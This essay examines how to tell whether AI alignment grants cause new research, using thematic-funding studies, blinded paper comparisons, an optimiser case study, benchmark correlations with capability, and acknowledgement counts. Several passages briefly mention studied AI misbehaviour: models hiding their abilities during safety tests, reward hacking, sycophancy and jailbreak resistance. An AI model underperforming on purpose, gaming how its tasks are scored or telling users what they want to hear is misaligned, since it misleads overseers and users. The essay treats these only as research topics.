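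*Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?* (Madsen and Nielsen, 2024) compared two groups of grant winners in physics, engineering and bioscience in Britain. One group held thematic grants, for which the funder had set the aims, and the other held grants for aims they had chosen themselves. Winners of thematic grants changed their research more, but both groups tended to return to their earlier interests when their grants ended.

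*Powerful Priorities or Inbuilt Incentives?* (Madsen, 2021) reports an earlier version of the study, in which Madsen and Nielsen sorted papers into 868 topics based on which papers cite each other. They then calculated the cosine similarity between each researcher's papers from before the grant and those resulting from it. The average similarity was 0.57 for 900 thematic grants and 0.66 for 9,575 others. After matching on career stage, discipline, citations and grant size, the gap was 0.084, and it averaged 0.054 across 72 versions of the analysis. The difference is real but not large, and researchers who applied for thematic money may already have been more willing to change topic.

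This measure shows how far researchers moved from their own past work, but not whether they moved toward the funder's topic. It may also exaggerate how much both groups changed, because the grant-period papers included only those that researchers had reported as results of the grant, and a single project is normally narrower than everything its leader publishes.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison group:

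| Study | Groups compared | Group that moved more | Could applying explain the gap? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mancuso and Broström | Winners and rejected applicants | Neither | No, both applied |
| Mancuso and Broström | Rejected applicants and matched non-applicants | Rejected applicants | Yes |
| Myers | Winners and losers with equally good proposals | Winners | No, both applied |
| Popp and colleagues | Funded scientists and matched controls | Funded scientists | Yes, if the controls did not apply |
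| Madsen and Nielsen | Winners of thematic grants and of other grants | Winners of thematic grants | Partly, as they applied to different schemes |

The clean-energy result doesn't necessarily conflict with the Swedish one. In the invented example, winners moved 0.11 further than non-applicants. An evaluator without data on rejected applicants would attribute all 0.11 to funding, although rejected applicants also moved 0.10 further than non-applicants. If Popp and colleagues compared winners with scientists who hadn't applied, their finding could come from the same difference between applicants and non-applicants. Their finding would also be harder to interpret if they took each grant's topic from the winner's own proposal, because scientists' papers should come to resemble their plans whether or not a particular funder pays.

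The real conflict is between Myers and the Swedish study, since both compared winners with losers. Award size does not seem to explain it, because the Swedish awards may well have been larger, yet winning one made no visible difference to a scientist's topics. The Swedish foundation spends about 600 million kronor a year on all its grants, and these calls produced about 19 winners a year, so the awards could have averaged up to about 32 million kronor ($3.3 million). NIH set aside $2–3 million for an entire competition, though that figure may cover only the first year.

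The wording of the calls is a more likely explanation. Some of the Swedish calls had titles as broad as "Applied mathematics" and "Smart Systems". A scientist who loses such a competition can probably take the idea to another funder, and one who wins can move on to many other projects without leaving the topic. NIH's calls were much narrower and often targeted areas with no active grants. Unsuccessful applicants could revise their proposals and submit them to NIH's ordinary competition, but there they would compete with proposals from all of biomedicine. The difference between ARPA-E and NSF's general calls also supports this explanation, although if ARPA-E's awards were also larger, it would be hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the wording.

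Mancuso and Broström suggest that their result may differ from Myers's because he studied biomedicine and used a different measure, based on medical subject headings. They would like to see both measures applied to the same papers, but could not do this themselves because only two of their calls were in medicine. Selection could also explain some of the difference. Myers compared proposals of equal quality, while the Swedish winners may have been close to finishing projects when they applied and ready to move on to something new soon after winning.

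For alignment, this suggests that a narrow call on a neglected question is more likely to show a funding effect than a broad call, and that most of a broad call's effect may come through unsuccessful applicants. This inference is based on a few funders that also differed in many other ways.

### Switching topics in machine learning

Changing research direction probably costs less in machine learning than in biomedicine. Myers notes that a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000. Someone who moves from image models to control evaluations can keep the same computers and programming tools, and can download many of the models they need. The $4 million figure is therefore probably much too high for most alignment research.

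The number of applications to the Alignment Project fits this guess. About 60 of the 800 applications won grants, which averaged £450,000, so each application was worth about £34,000 on average. Newcomers would have had little reason to apply if changing direction cost them millions. But the AI Security Institute would need to say how many of the 800 were newcomers before anyone could conclude that changing direction costs less than that.

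Myers also counts scientists' specialised knowledge and their preferences about what to study among the obstacles to changing topic, and neither is obviously weaker in computer science. A professor who changes topic may have students halfway through their theses. The professor's reputation may also count for less in the new field, as the lower citations of the Swiss applicants in the study by Ayoubi and colleagues suggest. Equipment still matters for some alignment experiments, which need a great deal of computing or access to the internals of a commercial model, while a mathematical project may need almost nothing. If a lack of equipment holds researchers back, newcomers should move further toward a call's theoretical topics than toward its large experiments.

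The effect of a grant would be harder to see if researchers could switch topics easily. If the work needs no special equipment, many rejected applicants will start it anyway, and the gap between funded and rejected applicants will shrink, as it did in Sweden. Researchers who never applied may also read a funder's list of open problems and pick one. The call would then look less effective than it was, because the comparison group would have changed topic too.

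In Sweden, the shift among applicants grew for about three years before levelling off. An evaluator might see a similar shift in machine learning after a year or two, because researchers often post papers online within months of finishing the work. But the short publication records that make early-career applicants hard to match also make their topic changes hard to measure. Even in Sweden, Mancuso and Broström had to fill in 14% of the yearly scores from neighbouring years. For a doctoral student with two papers, switching projects once would change the score a lot.

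None of these studies reports a separate result for machine learning. The Swedish data may be the closest available, since the foundation's calls included software, cybersecurity and big data. Mancuso and Broström count 43 winners in information and communication technology. Analyzing that field separately would take little work, but if precision falls with sample size in the usual way, the margin of error on the gap between winners and losers would be about 0.11 standard deviations. That is nearly as large as the entire shift among rejected applicants, so the result would probably be inconclusive.

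A better test would use the alignment calls of 2025. The evaluator would collect papers from the two years before and the two years after each call, for winners, rejected applicants and matched researchers who never applied, and group the researchers by how close their earlier work was to the call's topic. If researchers who started far away covered much of the distance within a year or two, on grants of ordinary size, then changing topic in machine learning takes little time or money. If nearly all the movement came from researchers who were already close, Myers's results would apply to machine learning better than the difference in equipment suggests.

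Grant size offers another check. If money persuades people to switch topics, larger grants should attract applicants whose previous work was further from the call's topic. Open Philanthropy's call offered $50,000 to $5 million, a range wide enough to look for this. But applicants chose how much to request, and established groups with expensive plans probably requested the most. A fair test would therefore need a funder to vary the amounts on offer for reasons unrelated to who was applying.

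## Telling a new label from new work

Topic similarity can't distinguish new work from new wording, so an evaluator also has to compare what researchers did before and after a grant.

Suppose Ines has a method for detecting when an image classifier is unsure about a medical scan. After winning her grant, she could do any of the following:

| | What Ines does | Methods | Data and measurements | Literature she uses |
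| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relabelled work | Runs the same tests on scans and calls a confident wrong diagnosis "misaligned" | Same | Same | Same |
| Transferred method | Tests whether a language model is unsure of a false answer that it gives to please a user | Same | New | Partly new |
| New work | Studies whether models hide their abilities during safety tests | New | New | Mostly new |

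Relabelled work adds nothing to alignment research, but a transferred method adds something because it uses old mathematics to answer a new question. The Alignment Project's grant to the economists Bergemann and Morris looks like a transfer of their existing tools. But the AI Security Institute says they will also study "memory design", because developers can design AI systems to forget. Existing theory may not cover that, so this part of the project could become new work.

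### A blinded comparison

A funder could check its winners' papers in five steps:

1. For each winner, pick one paper from the two years before the call and one that the grant paid for.
2. Remove names, dates, titles, abstracts, introductions, conclusions and acknowledgements, and replace alignment terms with neutral ones. For example, "deceptive answer" becomes "answer of type A".
3. Ask two experts, who don't know which paper came first, whether the methods, data, baselines and metrics differ. (Baselines are the existing methods a paper compares itself with, and metrics are the quantities it reports.)
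4. Compare the reference lists, and note where in the paper each new reference appears.
5. Give the experts the complete papers and ask whether the later one would read the same to someone who had never heard of the call.

Experts should still be able to spot a new question in an experimental paper after the introduction is removed, because a new question normally changes what the researchers measure. Theory papers are harder to judge this way. The only sign of a new question may be an assumption or a definition, so the experts need to see those in full.

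Where the new references appear in a paper matters because citations are easy to add. Suppose Ines's later paper has 50 references, 38 of which she also cited in the earlier one. If the other 12 all appear in the introduction, she has probably just added background, but if she took a dataset and two baselines from them, alignment research has changed her experiment.

Most researchers' work changes over a few years anyway, so the experts should also rate pairs of papers by people who never applied, without knowing which pairs these are. The evaluator can also rewrite an old paper in alignment vocabulary and check whether the experts recognise it as the same work.

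A language model could rate hundreds of pairs at little cost. But it may have seen the published papers during training and recognise them even with the names removed. It should rate each pair in both orders, and the evaluator should check a sample of its ratings against the experts'. Agreement between two runs of the same model is weak evidence that the ratings are accurate, because both runs are likely to make the same mistakes.

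### How far the raters agree

Two raters who mostly choose the same popular category will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)*

*pₒ* is the share of projects on which the raters agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree if each used the categories equally often but at random. Here are invented ratings of 60 projects:

| | Rater B: relabelled | Rater B: transferred | Rater B: new | Total |
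| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rater A: relabelled | 12 | 5 | 1 | 18 |
| Rater A: transferred | 4 | 20 | 4 | 28 |
| Rater A: new | 0 | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 16 | 28 | 16 | 60 |

The raters agree on 43 projects (12 + 20 + 11), so *pₒ* is 0.72. Chance agreement is (18 × 16 + 28 × 28 + 14 × 16) ÷ 60², or 0.36. Kappa is therefore 0.56, which most researchers would call moderate agreement.

The two raters agree on only 12 relabelled projects, although their totals are similar, at 18 and 16. At least one rater chose the label for 22 projects. The evaluator should report the relabelled share as a range of 20% to 37% and ask a third expert about the disputed projects. Even a high kappa wouldn't prove the raters right, because good rewording could fool them both.

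### An optimiser from physics

One Alignment Project grant shows how hard it can be to tell new work from relabeled work. It went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford for work on Energy Conserving Descent (ECD), a method of training neural networks.

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that measures its errors. An optimiser is the rule for making these adjustments. Standard optimisers behave like a ball that rolls downhill and loses energy to friction, while ECD behaves like a ball with no friction. In one version, the ball gets heavier as the loss falls, so it slows down near the bottom and can't get stuck in a high valley on the way.

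*Born-Infeld (BI) for AI* (De Luca and Silverstein, 2022) introduced ECD and derived a formula for how its results should be distributed. *Improving Energy Conserving Descent for Machine Learning* (De Luca, Gatti and Silverstein, 2023) added a setting that concentrates the results at low loss. Three years before the call, ECD therefore already had the predictability that the funded project relies on.

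ECD did badly on transformers, the networks behind current language models. In *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026) traced this to rotations of the parameters that don't affect a model's output but use up some of the optimiser's motion. They added random biases to the attention mechanism, which decides how much weight a model gives each earlier word. In a small language model, this lowered ECD's best loss from 3.93 to 3.35, close to the 3.33 of SOAP, a standard optimiser that needs more memory. The average improvement on logic puzzles was not statistically significant.

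| | 2022 | 2023 | Early 2026 | Public summary of the funded plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Can an optimiser work without friction? | Can ECD match standard optimisers? | Why does ECD do badly on transformers? | Does ECD work at scale, and can it steer training toward aligned solutions? |
| Tested on | Artificial functions, equations, small image datasets | Small and medium machine-learning benchmarks | A language model with 124 million parameters | Transformers at "meaningful scale" |
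| Baselines | Gradient descent with momentum | The same, plus Adam and AdamW | Gradient descent with momentum, AdamW, SOAP | None named |
| Measurements | Loss, accuracy | Loss, accuracy | Loss, logic puzzles, which words attention favours | Convergence, performance, control over the solution |

Part of the plan continues earlier work. The AI Security Institute says the project will test a "key technical change in transformer attention blocks", which appears to be the one Silverstein and colleagues had already tried. Their preprint is dated 2 February 2026, less than three months after the institute was due to notify winners, between 5 and 19 November 2025. They credit the Simons programmes for Silverstein's funding and don't mention the Alignment Project. The attention change would therefore probably exist without the grant, though larger tests of it might not.

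A keyword search could misclassify this preprint, because it uses "alignment" many times for the angle between two lists of numbers inside the model.

The other part of the plan is to examine whether ECD can steer training toward "more complex, aligned solutions rather than simpler, misaligned ones". None of the three papers tests this, so it would be a transferred method. The call's research agenda, *Learning Theory* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), includes almost the same question: which optimisers make a model more likely to behave helpfully or deceptively.

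The difference between the plan and the earlier papers doesn't reveal anyone's motives. Some of the plan's wording may come from AISI, which helped shortlisted teams revise their proposals and published the summary. AISI also lists momentum, batch sizes and learning rates as open problems in the same agenda. Ordinary research on optimisers was therefore within the call, and a team could do what the funder requested without changing its research much.

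### What would settle the case

ECD's formula doesn't yet answer the steering question. In the version that Silverstein and colleagues give, the probability of ending at a particular set of parameters is

*p(Θ) ∝ (F(Θ) − F₀)^(−ηd/2)*

*Θ* is the parameters, *F* is the loss, *F₀* is a guess at the lowest possible loss, *d* is the number of parameters and *η* is a setting the researcher chooses. Two networks with the same loss are equally likely. Suppose nine misaligned networks exist for each aligned one at every level of loss (an invented ratio). ECD would then produce a misaligned network 90% of the time, and raising *η* would not help, because it favours low loss equally in both kinds. To steer training, the team would have to change the loss or find some other difference between the two kinds that an optimiser can use.

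A convincing experiment would start with a task on which an intended solution and a harmful shortcut fit the training data equally well. The team would predict how often ECD reaches each one, train many networks with ECD and with AdamW to the same loss, and count how many reach each solution. It would then change a setting in a way it expects to favour the intended solution and check whether more networks reach it. A negative result would also be alignment research, because it would answer the question.

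Tests on larger models could follow the approach in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026). Africa and Mani applied seven versions of consistency training, which teaches a model to give similar answers to related inputs, to 108 models deliberately trained to misbehave. The training generally reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) but increased sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). If the ECD project reported results like these for different optimisers, the alignment question would be obvious even without the introduction.

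If the project's papers report only faster training and lower loss, the experts should classify them as relabelled. They could compare the papers with *Classical and Quantum Speedups for Non-Convex Optimization via Energy Conserving Descent* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which had other funding and presents ECD purely as an optimisation method. It proves that ECD escapes a poor solution exponentially faster than standard gradient descent in a simple one-dimensional problem. If the grant's papers read like this one without their introductions, the grant may have paid for good optimisation research, but it hasn't yet produced the alignment research in the plan.

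### Safety scores that rise with capability

New work can also be less additional than it looks if it improves something that would have improved anyway as models got better. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for this in the benchmarks that researchers use to measure safety. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model. They then calculated how closely the ranking of models by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark:

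| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people should prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33% |
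| GCG | Resists automatically generated jailbreaks | −28% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's view | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 68% with each other. By that standard, TruthfulQA measured much the same thing as an ordinary knowledge test. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, so progress on it was unlikely to be a by-product of capability gains.

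Ren and colleagues suggest that researchers may describe capability work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers, but they present no data on grants. Their correlations can't show whether a particular researcher relabelled anything. Ines could move from medical scans to TruthfulQA, pass the blinded comparison easily and still produce an improvement that would have come with the next generation of models anyway.

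A benchmark with a high correlation across models can still be useful for comparing methods on a single model. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which combines a model's accuracy with how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Across chat models, its correlation with accuracy is 95.5%, but it can still help researchers compare ways of correcting one model's confidence. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will limit a benchmark to such uses once it becomes popular.

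The correlations describe models from 2024 and earlier, and Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking them as training methods change. Some later work controls for capability directly. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems propose training methods to improve scores on safety benchmarks while preserving general capability. The best methods significantly reduced ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy and deception. This supports the idea that safety and capability can change independently, but the study didn't test whether the 2024 correlations still hold.

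Overlap with capabilities research may not be a sign of fake safety work. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that most research that helps people direct AI systems probably also makes those systems more capable. If so, a funder that rejected everything correlated with capability would reject some real alignment research. The essay also gives reasons to doubt that institutions can reliably tell real solutions from fake ones without a mature science of AI. The blinded comparison has the same limit, because experts can recognize a new question without knowing whether the answer would work.

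### Proposals written with language models

Reading proposals may not be a reliable way to identify relabelling earlier, because language models have made it easy to match a funder's wording. An applicant may discuss the call's problems in detail without intending to work on them.

Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, studied proposals to the US agencies NSF and NIH. They had every proposal, funded or rejected, that two large universities submitted for projects starting from 2021 to 2025, and the public summaries of all awards from both agencies. They estimated how much of each text a language model had written or edited by comparing its words with those in 2021 abstracts and in GPT-3.5 rewrites of the same abstracts. AI use rose sharply from 2023.

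They then measured how much each abstract differed from those the same agency had funded the year before. NSF awards with high AI use ranked about 5 percentile points lower for distinctiveness than those with low use, and NIH awards about 4 points lower. These estimates compare texts by the same researcher. At NIH, high AI use was also associated with a success rate about 4 percentage points higher and about 5% more papers, but not with more of the most highly cited papers. At NSF, it was not associated with a higher success rate or more papers. According to Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026), the difference between the agencies remained when the team looked only at biomedical research.

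Qian and colleagues interpret the loss of distinctiveness as a convergence of ideas, but it could also be partly a convergence of style, because a language model may make two different projects sound alike. The GPT-3.5 versions of the 2021 abstracts contain the same ideas as the originals, so if they also score as less distinctive, the wording alone explains some of the effect. The results are also correlations, and researchers may use AI more for their safer projects. Finally, the study measures closeness to recent grants, which is not quite the same as closeness to a call.

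Even if only the style is converging, proposals become weaker evidence of intent. Suppose half of a call's applicants plan new work and half plan to relabel. Before language models, 80% of the first group and 20% of the second matched the call's wording, so a matching proposal came from someone planning new work 80% of the time. If cheap rewriting raises those shares to 90% and 75%, the figure falls to 55%. (All of these numbers are invented.)

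NIH said in July 2025 that it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicants' own work, while NSF encourages applicants to disclose AI use. Reviewers can't use either policy to judge whether a team will do what it proposes. Pilot results on the new question are better evidence because they take work to produce. A budget for someone with alignment experience is also better evidence, as is a named experiment whose failure would make the team change its approach.

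### When a label attracts people

Relabelling makes old work easier for alignment researchers to find, and it may also attract new people to the field. Suppose a robotics laboratory wins an alignment grant and continues its old experiments under a new name. Two doctoral students join because they want to work on alignment, and one of them designs a new test for whether a robot has learned the wrong goal. The call led to that test, even though the funded project produced no new research.

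But the students might have joined another alignment group if the laboratory had kept its old description. The second student might also spend four years on ordinary robotics, believing it is alignment research. Ren and colleagues worry that people across the field similarly mistake gains in capability for progress on safety.

An evaluator can put the students' papers through the same blinded comparison, using the laboratory's earlier papers as the baseline. If the students' questions and measurements are new, the evaluator should then ask what the students would have worked on if the laboratory hadn't changed its description.

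## Crediting papers to funders through acknowledgements

An evaluator can compare papers in pairs for 60 projects, but not for a whole field. Acknowledgements, the notes in which researchers thank their funders, are easier to collect in bulk, and an evaluator can read them without access to a funder's files. They show who researchers say funded them, but not what the researchers would have done without the money.

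### From papers to grants

The evaluator starts with a list of papers, and how that list is built affects the result. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, an earlier collection of papers on transformative AI, found papers mainly by asking safety organisations what they had produced and by following references in review articles. This method easily misses people who work outside those organisations, so it will tend to exaggerate the organisations' share of the field. One compiler also considered some papers borderline because they would probably exist even if nobody did research for the sake of safe transformative AI. An evaluator who excluded such papers would remove some of the work least likely to be additional before counting.

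A public tracker of AI safety research, released in 2026, avoids both problems by starting with every paper that the three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) have accepted since 2019. Its compilers used a language model to classify each paper, from its title and abstract, as AI safety, a neighbouring subject such as fairness, or general capabilities. These categories have fuzzy borders, so the compilers published the model's reasoning for every paper.

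The next step is to find the funding statements. In *Funding Data from Publication Acknowledgements* (2016), Grassano, Rotolo and colleagues read 7,510 cancer papers from 2011 that had at least one author in the UK. They found funders named in acknowledgements, separate funding sections and declarations of interest. Because "support" could mean a grant, free software or advice, they counted an organisation only if the text suggested that it had paid.

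Automatic extraction of funders from acknowledgements is often wrong. In one of the cancer papers, the authors stated that nobody had funded the study, then listed the agencies and companies that had funded their institutions for other work. Web of Science, a publication database, recorded all of them as funders of the paper. Among papers with funders in both sources, Web of Science listed too many funders for 21.5% and too few for 10.5%. The tracker's compilers searched for a fixed list of safety organisations, programmes and funders, then had a language model check whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention.

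The evaluator then has to merge different names for the same funder. Merging reduced the number of funders in the cancer papers' Web of Science records from 6,714 to 3,541. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025), a study of ten AI conferences, started with 78,333 names, checked the most frequent ones by hand, and used approximate text matching to find more variants of the companies already identified. Alignment funders' names also need merging. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. If the evaluator searched for only the old names, both would seem to have stopped funding research.

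Linking a paper to a particular grant is harder still. The best evidence is a grant number, but *Getting to the bottom of research funding* notes that authors often leave it out. They may also publish the results after the grant has ended. Even with a number, no single database is complete. *Searching by grant number* looked for papers from one NIH award and found 93% of its eventual total in PubMed and 87% in NIH's own database.

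Funders can also ask grantees to list their papers. *Linking Publications to Funding at Project Level* (2020) describes a dataset of publications that research projects reported to the European Union. Such lists can include papers whose authors forgot to acknowledge the funder, but also papers that had little to do with the grant, since grantees want to look productive.

### Dividing credit among several funders

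The cancer papers that named any funder named an average of 3.3. Suppose one of Ines's papers names a foundation that gave her $300,000, an NSF grant of $600,000 and a student fellowship of $100,000. An evaluator could divide the credit in three ways:

| Rule | Foundation | NSF | Fellowship | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full credit to everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Equal shares | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
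| Shares in proportion to money | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1 |

Giving every acknowledged funder full credit for a paper works for counting how many papers one funder helped pay for, but adding up several funders' totals counts jointly funded papers more than once. Splitting credit equally avoids double counting but gives a fellowship as much credit as a grant six times its size. Splitting credit in proportion to funding requires amounts that acknowledgements rarely give. None of these three rules measures whether the funding created new research.

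Acknowledgements also usually don't show which author received which grant. The US National Institutes of Health appeared in 11.5% of the cancer papers that named a funder, about as often as the UK's Medical Research Council. Grassano and colleagues think much of this American money went to the British authors' foreign collaborators.

Acknowledgements can omit a funder entirely when it gives through another funder. The Long-Term Future Fund has received about half of its money from Open Philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy also contributed to NSF's call. Open Philanthropy may therefore have partly funded a paper whose acknowledgements name only the Long-Term Future Fund or NSF.

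### Safety papers at three conferences

The tracker's language model classified 2,328 of 55,794 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety:

| Year | Safety papers as a share of all papers | Number of safety papers | All papers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
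| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The conferences grew more than fourfold. If safety's share of papers had stayed at its 2019 level, they would have accepted about 40 safety papers in 2026 instead of 999, so nearly all of the increase came from safety's growing share.

The compilers obtained the full text of about 2,300 safety papers. About 600 of these, or 26%, had a verified link to an organisation or funder on their list. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8.

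Many of the 600 links come from authors' affiliations instead of grants. The list includes AI companies, and Google DeepMind alone had authors on 107 papers. The three funders' papers add up to at most 138, about 6% of the full texts. The results also depend on which organisations are listed. When the compilers credited each paper to the organisation that led it, the largest producers were MATS, a fellowship programme, with 48 papers, and Mila, a Montreal research institute, with 46. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, a Georgetown University group that tracks emerging technology, instead ranks Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford highest in its own count. A safety paper by a Stanford professor would have no link in the tracker unless it also involved an organisation on the list.

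In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to a listed organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text did (16%). The number of papers with a link rose by 145 and the number without one by 800, so about 85% of the growth came from papers with no visible link to the organisations and funders that specialise in safety.

The 2019 share is a poor baseline because reclassifying a single paper would change it by 11 percentage points. If the yearly counts use the same definition as the total of 600, a third of the 1,350 papers from before 2026 (about 450) had a link. The fall from a third to 16% is smaller than the fall from 56%, but it is based on far more papers.

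### Influence that leaves no acknowledgement

This decline in the linked share could have happened whether or not funders caused the field to grow. Funders may have paid for the first few dozen researchers, whose papers and students then drew in hundreds of others on ordinary university salaries. Or the release of ChatGPT may have drawn in the newcomers, with funders making little difference.

The timing gives some support to ChatGPT as an explanation for the growth in safety papers. OpenAI released it in November 2022, and the number of safety papers rose from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024, the largest proportional jump since 2020. But funders' budgets and the number of people with safety training were growing too.

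Missing credits explain some of the gap. The compilers estimate that they missed about 10% of organisational affiliations, partly because they searched only the first page and the start of the acknowledgements. Authors also forget to credit their funders. Grassano and colleagues cite one study in which 75% of papers funded by Australia's medical research council acknowledged it, and another in which only 53% of papers from Dutch climate programmes contained any funding information.

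Their own estimate for cancer is much lower. They emailed authors whose papers named no funder, and concluded that under 3% of all the papers had external funding that the authors or publisher had left out entirely. That is about 5% or 6% of the externally funded papers. But only 77 authors replied, and about 13 reported an omitted funder. The estimate also excludes papers that name one funder but omit another.

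Machine-learning papers may omit their funders more often than papers in other fields. Gnewuch and Ruas found no funder on record for 53% of the ICLR and ICML papers from 2018 to 2022, the highest share among the fields they studied. Some of these papers had no external funding, but others probably had it and didn't mention it. Gnewuch and Ruas treat their counts of funded papers as a lower bound.

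If *A* is the number of papers that name a funder and *m* is the share of its papers that fail to name it, then

*papers with the funder's money = A ÷ (1 − m)*

If the Australian omission rate of 25% applied, the number of papers funded by Open Philanthropy would rise from 120 to 160. At the Dutch rate of 47%, it would rise to about 226, which is still only 10% of the full texts. Correcting for omitted acknowledgements alone therefore wouldn't show that Open Philanthropy directly funded most of the field.

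Unsubmitted work is a larger gap in the count, because the tracker excludes workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, and alignment researchers publish a lot in those forms. Open Philanthropy gave $25.4 million between 2021 and 2023 to Redwood Research, which helped found research on AI control, but only 9 of the 2,328 papers are mainly about AI control, including control evaluations. Some control papers may be under other headings, because the model gave each paper only one. The tracker also includes almost nothing from the first alignment call, because the 43 papers that FLI counted had appeared by 2017, two years before the tracker begins.

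Acknowledgements can also miss a funder that paid for a researcher's training. Suppose a 2020 grant pays for one of Ines's doctoral students, who becomes a professor and publishes a safety paper in 2026, funded by a general science grant. She has no reason to thank the 2020 funder in that paper, even if she would never have entered the field without its grant.

Acknowledgements record even less of a funder's influence when it spreads through ideas. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Companies then made it a standard part of building chatbots, and the number of preprints matching a set of related keywords rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. A paper that improves RLHF today won't acknowledge the funders of the early work. But those funders can't take credit for all 1,777 papers,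 because a technique this useful might have become popular soon anyway.

### Credits in the wrong place

The number of papers that thank a funder can be about right even when many of the individual credits are wrong. In an invented field of 200 papers, suppose an evaluator somehow knew which ones existed because of a call:

| | Names the funder | Doesn't name the funder | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
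| Exists because of the call | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| Would exist anyway | 30 | 125 | 155 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Counting acknowledgements gives 50 papers, close to the 45 that the call actually caused. But 30 of the 50 would have existed anyway, and the count misses 25 papers that the call did cause. These errors nearly cancel only because of the numbers in this example. If more groups relabelled existing work to win grants, the count would rise even though the call had caused no more papers.

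Researchers have ordinary reasons to acknowledge a grant that had little effect on their work. A group with several grants may charge an experiment to whichever one has money left, and a team with a nearly finished paper may add a new funder because it needs results to report to that funder. Authors also tend to acknowledge outside funders but not their own institution's funding, according to *Research Funding in the Middle East and North Africa* (2023). If a university pays a researcher's salary and a foundation pays for a month of computing, the paper may acknowledge only the foundation.

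For a funding call, the most important omission from acknowledgement counts is the work of rejected applicants. They have no grant to acknowledge, so the counts put the application effect at zero, whatever its real size. If the Swedish calls caused the change of topic among rejected applicants, the counts would miss most of the calls' effect.

An accurate acknowledgement can still make a funder's contribution look larger than it was. If Silverstein and Ganguli test the earlier change to transformers on larger models and thank the AI Security Institute, a reader could easily credit the Institute with the original idea as well as the tests.

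### Money and papers out of step

If grants produce papers, the number of papers on a topic should rise some time after its funding does. A 2026 genealogy of AI safety research has data for checking this. Its compiler recorded by hand 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, such as grants, publications and the founding of organisations, and sorted them into 18 research directions. The compiler also counted preprints that matched keywords for 23 directions.

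| Direction | Recorded grants | Preprints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability | About $1 million in total | 69 in 2021, 657 in 2025 |
| RLHF | None under its own heading | 25 in 2021, 1,777 in 2025 |
| Evaluations | None before 2024, then about $97 million | Roughly in line with the money |
| Control | From 2021 | Rose after the first grants |
| Governance | $0.4 million in 2018, $18.4 million in 2023 | Fewer than the money would predict |

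In the genealogy, interpretability has about 37 times as many preprints as its grants would predict at the field's average rate of papers per dollar. AI companies pay for much of this research from their own budgets. The ratio also depends heavily on how grants are labelled, because the genealogy classes $326 million of them as field-building, and some of that money may have supported people who study interpretability. If interpretability grants actually totalled $10 million instead of $1 million, the ratio would fall from 37 to about 4.

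The timing is also hard to interpret. A combined search, with duplicates removed, found 351 safety preprints in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025, while Open Philanthropy's recorded spending on technical safety peaked at $81.7 million in 2021. The growth in papers might be an effect of the funding delayed by a few years, or it might be a response to ChatGPT. With only a handful of yearly totals and many possible delays, an evaluator could find a delay that fits either explanation.

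A single large grant can also distort the totals. Open Philanthropy's spending jumped to $43.2 million in 2017, but $30 million of that was one grant to OpenAI. For 2024, the genealogy's own count is about $28 million, while Open Philanthropy's figure is about $50 million.

The compiler warns that the number of events partly reflects how closely each period was searched, and recent years were searched more closely. Keywords are also unreliable. "Interpretability" alone matched so much general machine learning that removing it from the search cut that direction's count severalfold. A new term can also make an old subject seem to begin in the year the term caught on. The compiler presents the causal explanations as interpretation, which is the most the data can support.

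### Starting from the grants

An evaluator can also work from grants to papers using Trace, a public database from the grantmaking platform Manifund. According to *Announcing Trace*, the database covers $2.8 billion of AI safety funding since 2003, in more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders to over 1,800 recipients. The genealogy has only 79 itemised grants, worth $764 million. Anyone can download Trace's records and correct them.

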